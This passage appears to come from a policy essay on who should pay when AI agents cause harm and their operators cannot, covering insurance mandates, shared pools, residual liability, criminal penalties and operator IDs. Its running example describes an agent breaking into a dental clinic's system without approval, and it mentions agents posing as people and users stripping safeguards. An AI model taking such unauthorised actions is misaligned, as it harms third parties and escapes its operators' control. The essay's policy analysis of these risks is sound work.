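Few companies seem to have bought such policies. Erin Kenneally said most had not in an interview for Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), but Kenneally's company sells evidence to help insurers price AI risk and benefits from concern about the gap. There is some demand for cover, at least in principle. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

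Shavell's condition that insurers can observe care may be hard to meet for AI agents. Li, an actuary, argues that the agents' limited records and unpredictable behaviour make the risk difficult to price.

Start-ups are trying to solve this problem. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has auditors try to make an agent fail or leak data, then bases the premium on how safe the agent is, according to Fortune (2025). Another start-up, Harbor, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If such monitoring works, a mandate for businesses would be much more attractive under Shavell's analysis. Hobbyists who run an agent at home for privacy would be harder to persuade to accept monitoring.

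Insurers also worry about one fault causing thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a $200,000 loss in a given year. It expects to pay $2 million a year. But if 3,000 of them use the same model and a faulty update makes all their agents fail, it owes $600 million. Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only new obstacle to insuring AI. The other difficulties they examine have precedents or require better security.

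### Nuclear power's shared pool

US nuclear power companies deal with rare, expensive accidents by sharing the cost. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The system now pays for an accident in stages:

1. The operator's private insurance pays up to $500 million per site.
2. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, that provides roughly $15 billion.
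3. If the harm is greater still, Congress decides what to do.

After a $3 billion nuclear accident, for example, insurance would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay about $26 million per reactor. The owners don't have to set this money aside in advance, so the pool costs little when there is no accident. The arrangement resembles shared residual liability for frontier AI companies, except that Congress also capped the nuclear industry's total liability.

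The cap weakens an operator's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, as does paying the same share for its own accident as for anyone else's. But an operator whose reactor melts down also loses the reactor, and sharing the cost gives operators a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though fear of stricter regulation and public opposition was probably at least as important a reason as the shared cost. Insurers covered the roughly $71 million paid after Three Mile Island, so no accident has yet drawn on the shared part of the pool.

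In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes requiring a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. Without rivals, that insurer wouldn't need to underprice risk to win customers, as some insurers have done. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, since the money would still be the developer's own.

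The nuclear system doesn't push reactors towards people who can't pay, because nobody can legally run one without a federal licence and few people could build one in secret. A mandate limited to frontier developers would be just as easy to enforce, but it wouldn't cover hobbyists.

### Enforcing a mandate on a home computer

A regulator needs some point at which to check for insurance. The Texas bond rule that Boomhower studied used an annual licence for this. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home needs neither a licence nor a company to switch the model on, so a regulator can't use either to check for insurance.

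An insurance requirement would be hard to enforce on people who download a model and run an agent on their own computers. The model's publisher could require proof of insurance before a download, but one person could then share copies with everyone else. The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, could include the same check, but users could delete it from the code. Police could search people's computers, but a free country seems unlikely to allow this just to find uninsured agents that book appointments. The authorities would usually discover that an agent was uninsured only after an accident, too late for insurance to cover the victim's losses.

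Insurance requirements are hard to enforce even for cars, which are large and have number plates. The Insurance Research Council estimates that roughly one in seven US drivers is uninsured. The share would presumably be much higher among people running agents at home.

Websites and payment companies may be better placed to enforce an insurance mandate. A clinic's booking site could accept only agents whose operators prove they are insured, much as a building owner asks a contractor for proof of insurance. This would work for an honest user whose agent uses the ordinary booking page, but it wouldn't stop an agent that pretends to be a person.

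Another approach is to pay victims from a fund. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured drivers. The money comes from a levy on insurers, and ultimately from insured drivers. A levy on paid models and computing could similarly compensate victims of uninsured agents. But it would not make uninsured hobbyists more careful, and it would slightly raise the price of paid agents relative to free ones.

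### Making the developer pay what the user can't

If few hobbyists buy insurance, the law could make the developer cover the shortfall. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, raise this possibility because the people who misuse AI may be judgment-proof. They favour insurance mandates and strict liability for some AI harms. Several of them work for an insurance group, which would gain from such mandates.

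The main economic analysis of this idea is *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, by Hay and Spier (2005). It examines who should pay when someone using a product harms a third party. If consumers can pay in full, it is best to make only them liable. They then want safe products because they would pay for accidents, and manufacturers compete to supply those products. If consumers are all alike but can't pay in full, the best rule is residual liability, under which the manufacturer pays whatever the consumer can't.

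Suppose, for example, that an agent costs $100 per user per year to provide and has a one-in-1,000 annual chance of causing a $200,000 loss to a stranger. For $30 more per user, the developer can add a lock that keeps the agent out of systems the user hasn't approved, reducing the chance to one in 4,000. Each user has $5,000, and competition keeps the price equal to the developer's costs.

| Per user per year | User alone liable | Developer pays the rest |
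|---|---|---|
| Lock included | No | Yes |
| Price | $100 | $178.75 |
| User's expected liability | $5 | $1.25 |
| Total cost to the user | $105 | $180 |
| Total cost to society | $300 | $180 |

If only the user is liable, the lock saves the user an expected $3.75, so nobody would pay $30 for it. Under residual liability, the lock saves the developer an expected $146.25, so the developer adds it. The higher price also discourages people from buying the agent if they value it at less than its $180 cost to society.

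Residual liability leaves users with something to lose, which they would not have if the developer had to pay for everything. But the user's incentive to take precautions is still very weak, because a precaution that halved the remaining risk would save society $25 and the user only about 63 cents. The developer has a much stronger incentive, and could build the precaution into the agent if it controls the harness.

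Residual liability works less well when users differ. Suppose half of them create $10 of expected harm and half create $90, but the developer can't tell them apart. The average is still $50, so everyone faces a total cost of about $180. A careful user who values the agent at $160 gives it up, although providing it would cost society only $140, while a reckless user who values it at $200 keeps it, although it costs society $220. If the people who want the agent most are also the most dangerous, the rule drives away careful users and keeps reckless ones.

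Hay and Spier also find that residual liability can distort product safety when consumers differ in wealth. In either case, making only the consumer liable may be better. Whether residual liability suits agents therefore depends largely on whether developers can tell risky users from safe ones. A company that runs the whole agent can charge more for risky permissions, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't charge by use.

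### Making hosting companies and platforms pay

A hosting company often knows more about who is running an agent than the model's developer does. *Holding Platforms Liable*, by Hua and Spier, considers a platform that connects firms with users, where some of the firms are harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for the harm, the platform need not be liable, because the firms' own liability deters them. If they can't, making the platform liable gives it a reason to raise its prices or to find and remove the harmful firms.

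Suppose a hosting company runs 1,000 agents and makes $20 a year from each. Fifty are dangerous, with $5,000 of expected harm each, and their operators have no money. Inspecting every agent would cost $10,000 in total and catch 40 of the dangerous ones. Without liability, the company would lose $10,800 by inspecting the agents and removing those 40, including $800 in lost fees. With full residual liability, it would also avoid $200,000 in expected damages.

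Full liability could also make the company too strict. Suppose it could catch the other ten dangerous agents with a crude rule that also removes 300 safe ones, each worth $300 a year to its user after fees. The rule would prevent $50,000 of harm but deprive users of $90,000 in benefits. The company would adopt it anyway, because it would avoid $50,000 in damages and lose only $6,200 in fees. If the company had to pay just 10% of the damages, it would still carry out the inspections, which would save it $20,000 in damages. It would not adopt the crude rule, because the $5,000 saved in damages would be less than the lost fees.

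Hua and Spier likewise find that the best rule may make a platform pay only part of the shortfall. The right share depends on how strongly platforms compete and whether the victims are customers or bystanders. Customers avoid a dangerous platform, so the platform has some reason to protect them even without liability. The dental clinic is a bystander, which strengthens the case for making the host pay.

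The same reasoning applies to sites that distribute add-ons, such as ClawHub with its 341 malicious skills. But a company that rents out computing power may not see what its customers run, and many customers would object if it looked. Shavell points out that making a third party liable directly improves care only if that party can observe the care being taken. Otherwise, partial liability may again be best. Companies may also respond to liability by keeping less capital in the business that is exposed to claims, which would create a new judgment-proof actor.

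### When companies restrict access

Residual liability covers harm caused by users who cannot pay damages, but only if they stay with a company that can. A developer that is liable for harm its users cause can raise its price, refuse some tasks or close accounts. Users who dislike these changes can move to an open-weight model, including one from a foreign developer beyond the court's reach.

In the example with the lock, each user caused $200 of expected harm before the rule, and each user who stays now causes $50. Suppose everyone who leaves switches to an agent run at home that causes $400 of expected harm per user. Total harm falls as long as fewer than about 43% of users leave. The rule can therefore reduce total harm even when many users leave, if it makes the company's own product much safer.

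The margin is much smaller if the company had already added the lock to protect its reputation. Residual liability then raises the price without making the agent safer. Each person who gives up agents altogether removes $50 of expected harm, while each who switches to the home agent adds $350. Expected harm therefore rises if more than one in eight of those who leave switch.

Residual liability for open-weight developers would partly close this gap. But a developer that gives its model away cannot raise its price to cover the liability, so it might stop publishing. Exempting free models would keep them available, but it would also give users of paid agents more reason to switch to them.

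Developers could reduce displacement by restricting only the most dangerous abilities. For example, anyone might be able to use an agent that books appointments, while users would need insurance or proof of a legitimate business to use one that can test other people's software for weaknesses. Most users would then have little reason to go elsewhere, but this would do less to keep those who want a restricted ability.

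### Making whoever runs or uses the agent answer for it

US policymakers have not settled whether developers or users should pay for harm caused by AI agents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who is responsible for a rogue agent. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

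*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an online forum, proposes instead that whoever runs a model be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. This would cover a company running an agent on someone else's computers and an individual running an open-weight model at home. A company couldn't avoid liability by switching to a free model, because it would still be running the model.

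This rule is clear, and it would make the large company pay when its own service wrecked the clinic's database. A commenter notes that it would also remove a reason developers have under negligence to avoid collecting evidence of risk. But the clinic could collect only $5,000 from the hobbyist. The post answers concerns about individuals by saying that only a tiny share of users run models themselves. That share might grow if strict liability made the companies' agents more expensive. Companies might also license their models to shell companies that run the agents.

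Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wants liability rules to focus on people who use AI to break the law. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the firm recommends presuming that users are responsible for what they prompt an AI to produce, unless the developer is clearly at fault. It argues that developers who were liable for their users' actions would make their products less useful or stop publishing open models. Large companies could absorb the legal costs, but start-ups might not be able to.

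That argument is strongest when someone deliberately uses an agent to commit fraud. The patient at the clinic didn't ask for a break-in, so it is unclear whether the presumption would apply. If it did, the clinic might have to pursue the patient even though a large company ran the agent.

a16z also wants each defendant to pay only its own share of the damages. In the earlier example with the hobbyist 90% at fault and the developer 10%, the clinic would collect $25,000 of its $200,000 loss. Such rules would avoid driving users away from the large companies, because they would give those companies little reason to restrict access. They would also leave victims unpaid, and give nobody with money much reason to prevent the accident.

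### Criminal penalties

A prison sentence can deter a hobbyist who has too little money to be deterred by a $200,000 judgment. In the clinic example, the approval step costs $1 per task but saves a hobbyist with $5,000 only 20 cents on average. The step becomes worthwhile if the hobbyist considers the penalty at least as bad as losing $25,000, or $250,000 if the authorities catch only one offender in ten.

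Most people would probably pay a lot to avoid even a short time in prison, so criminal law could provide a large enough penalty. But that penalty is hard to justify when the hobbyist only wanted an appointment. Criminal liability usually requires knowledge or intent, and the forum post proposes meeting that requirement by asking whether the AI itself acted intentionally and, if it did, treating its intent as the deployer's. One commenter compared this to punishing a dog's owner as if the owner had bitten the victim.

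A narrower offence would be easier to justify. Lawmakers could punish people for removing safeguards from an agent and connecting it to other people's systems, or for running a high-risk agent without the required insurance. Prosecutors would have to prove what the person did beforehand, not what they expected the agent to do.

Commenters on the post also objected that people would set up a limited liability company to run their agents, so that any conviction would fall on the company. A fine would do little to deter a company with only $100. The people behind a company can still be prosecuted for crimes they commit themselves, so a law on unsafe deployment should specify which individuals are responsible. Harsh penalties might otherwise encourage people to hide behind shell companies or false names.

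### Identifying the operator

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), proposes identifiers for individual running copies of AI systems. An investigator could use an identifier to find out who to contact after an accident, and a website could check it before dealing with an agent.

An AI agent could present a signed credential when it visits a website, since a broadcast like a drone's remote identification would make little sense for software. The site would not need the operator's name. A trusted company could hold the name and release it only after a court order, which would protect users' privacy better than publishing it.

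A hobbyist can run an agent without a credential, just as a drone pilot can fly an old drone that broadcasts nothing. Websites can discourage this by refusing unidentified agents or giving them less access. This doesn't require inspecting home computers, but it could also block people with good reasons for anonymity. If the rules were too burdensome, more people might make their agents look like ordinary browsers, leaving websites with less information than before.

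Identification would probably help most with accidents caused by ordinary users. The agent that broke into the clinic's system would have visited the booking page first, so the clinic would already have the agent's credential. Identification would help less with criminals, who would use a stolen credential or none.

### Safety rules set in advance

A safety rule applies before anyone gets hurt, so it can work even if the person who causes an accident could never pay. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) shows why a government might use both safety rules and liability. Regulators usually know less than companies about the risks of a particular product, so they should set a basic standard that suits most cases. Liability then gives companies that can pay a reason to exceed that standard where the danger is greater.

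For agents, lawmakers could require developers to test models before release, or to make harnesses ask for approval before changing anything on another person's system. Hobbyists who kept the default settings would then be safer even if they had never thought about liability. This could matter a lot if most hobbyists are careless because they don't understand the risks, as the early history of OpenClaw suggests.

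Several governments are moving toward such rules. In July 2026, Illinois adopted an AI safety law modelled on those of California and New York (Dougherty, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

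a16z objects that audits and assessments cost start-ups more, relative to their size, than they cost large companies, and that they measure paperwork instead of harm. Rules limited to the most capable models would avoid much of the burden on start-ups. The power to block a release could prevent a dangerous open-weight model from reaching hobbyists at all. But once a model is public, people can remove its safeguards, and a foreign developer may publish an equivalent. A rule that applies only at home could therefore send users abroad for their models, much as liability could.

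### Which rules reach which actors

The table shows how each rule applies to the four kinds of judgment-proof actor. The last column gives the most likely way the rule could cause displacement.

| Rule | Few assets | Can't be identified | Abroad | Assets kept out of reach | Where risky use might go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | Keeps them out if someone checks | No | Only if they must hold assets locally | Only if the assets must stay in the business | People who ignore the rule |
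| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if enforced | No | Yes, if they need a local insurer | Yes | Uninsured agents at home |
| Residual liability for developers | Yes | Yes, if the victim can identify the model | Yes, if the developer is within reach | Yes | Open-weight models from developers out of reach |
| Residual liability for hosting companies | Yes | Yes, if the victim can identify the host | Yes, if the host is within reach | Yes | Home computers and foreign hosts |
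| Liability only for whoever runs or uses the agent | No | No | No | No | Shell companies that run agents for others |
| Criminal penalties | Yes | No | Only if the other country cooperates | Yes, if the law reaches the people in charge | Anonymous or foreign operators |
| Operator identification | Not by itself | Yes, unless they evade it | Helps to find them but not to collect | Not by itself | Agents disguised as people |
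| Safety rules for developers | Yes, unless they remove the safeguards | Yes, unless they remove the safeguards | Only if their developer follows the rules | Yes, unless they remove the safeguards | Older, altered or foreign models |
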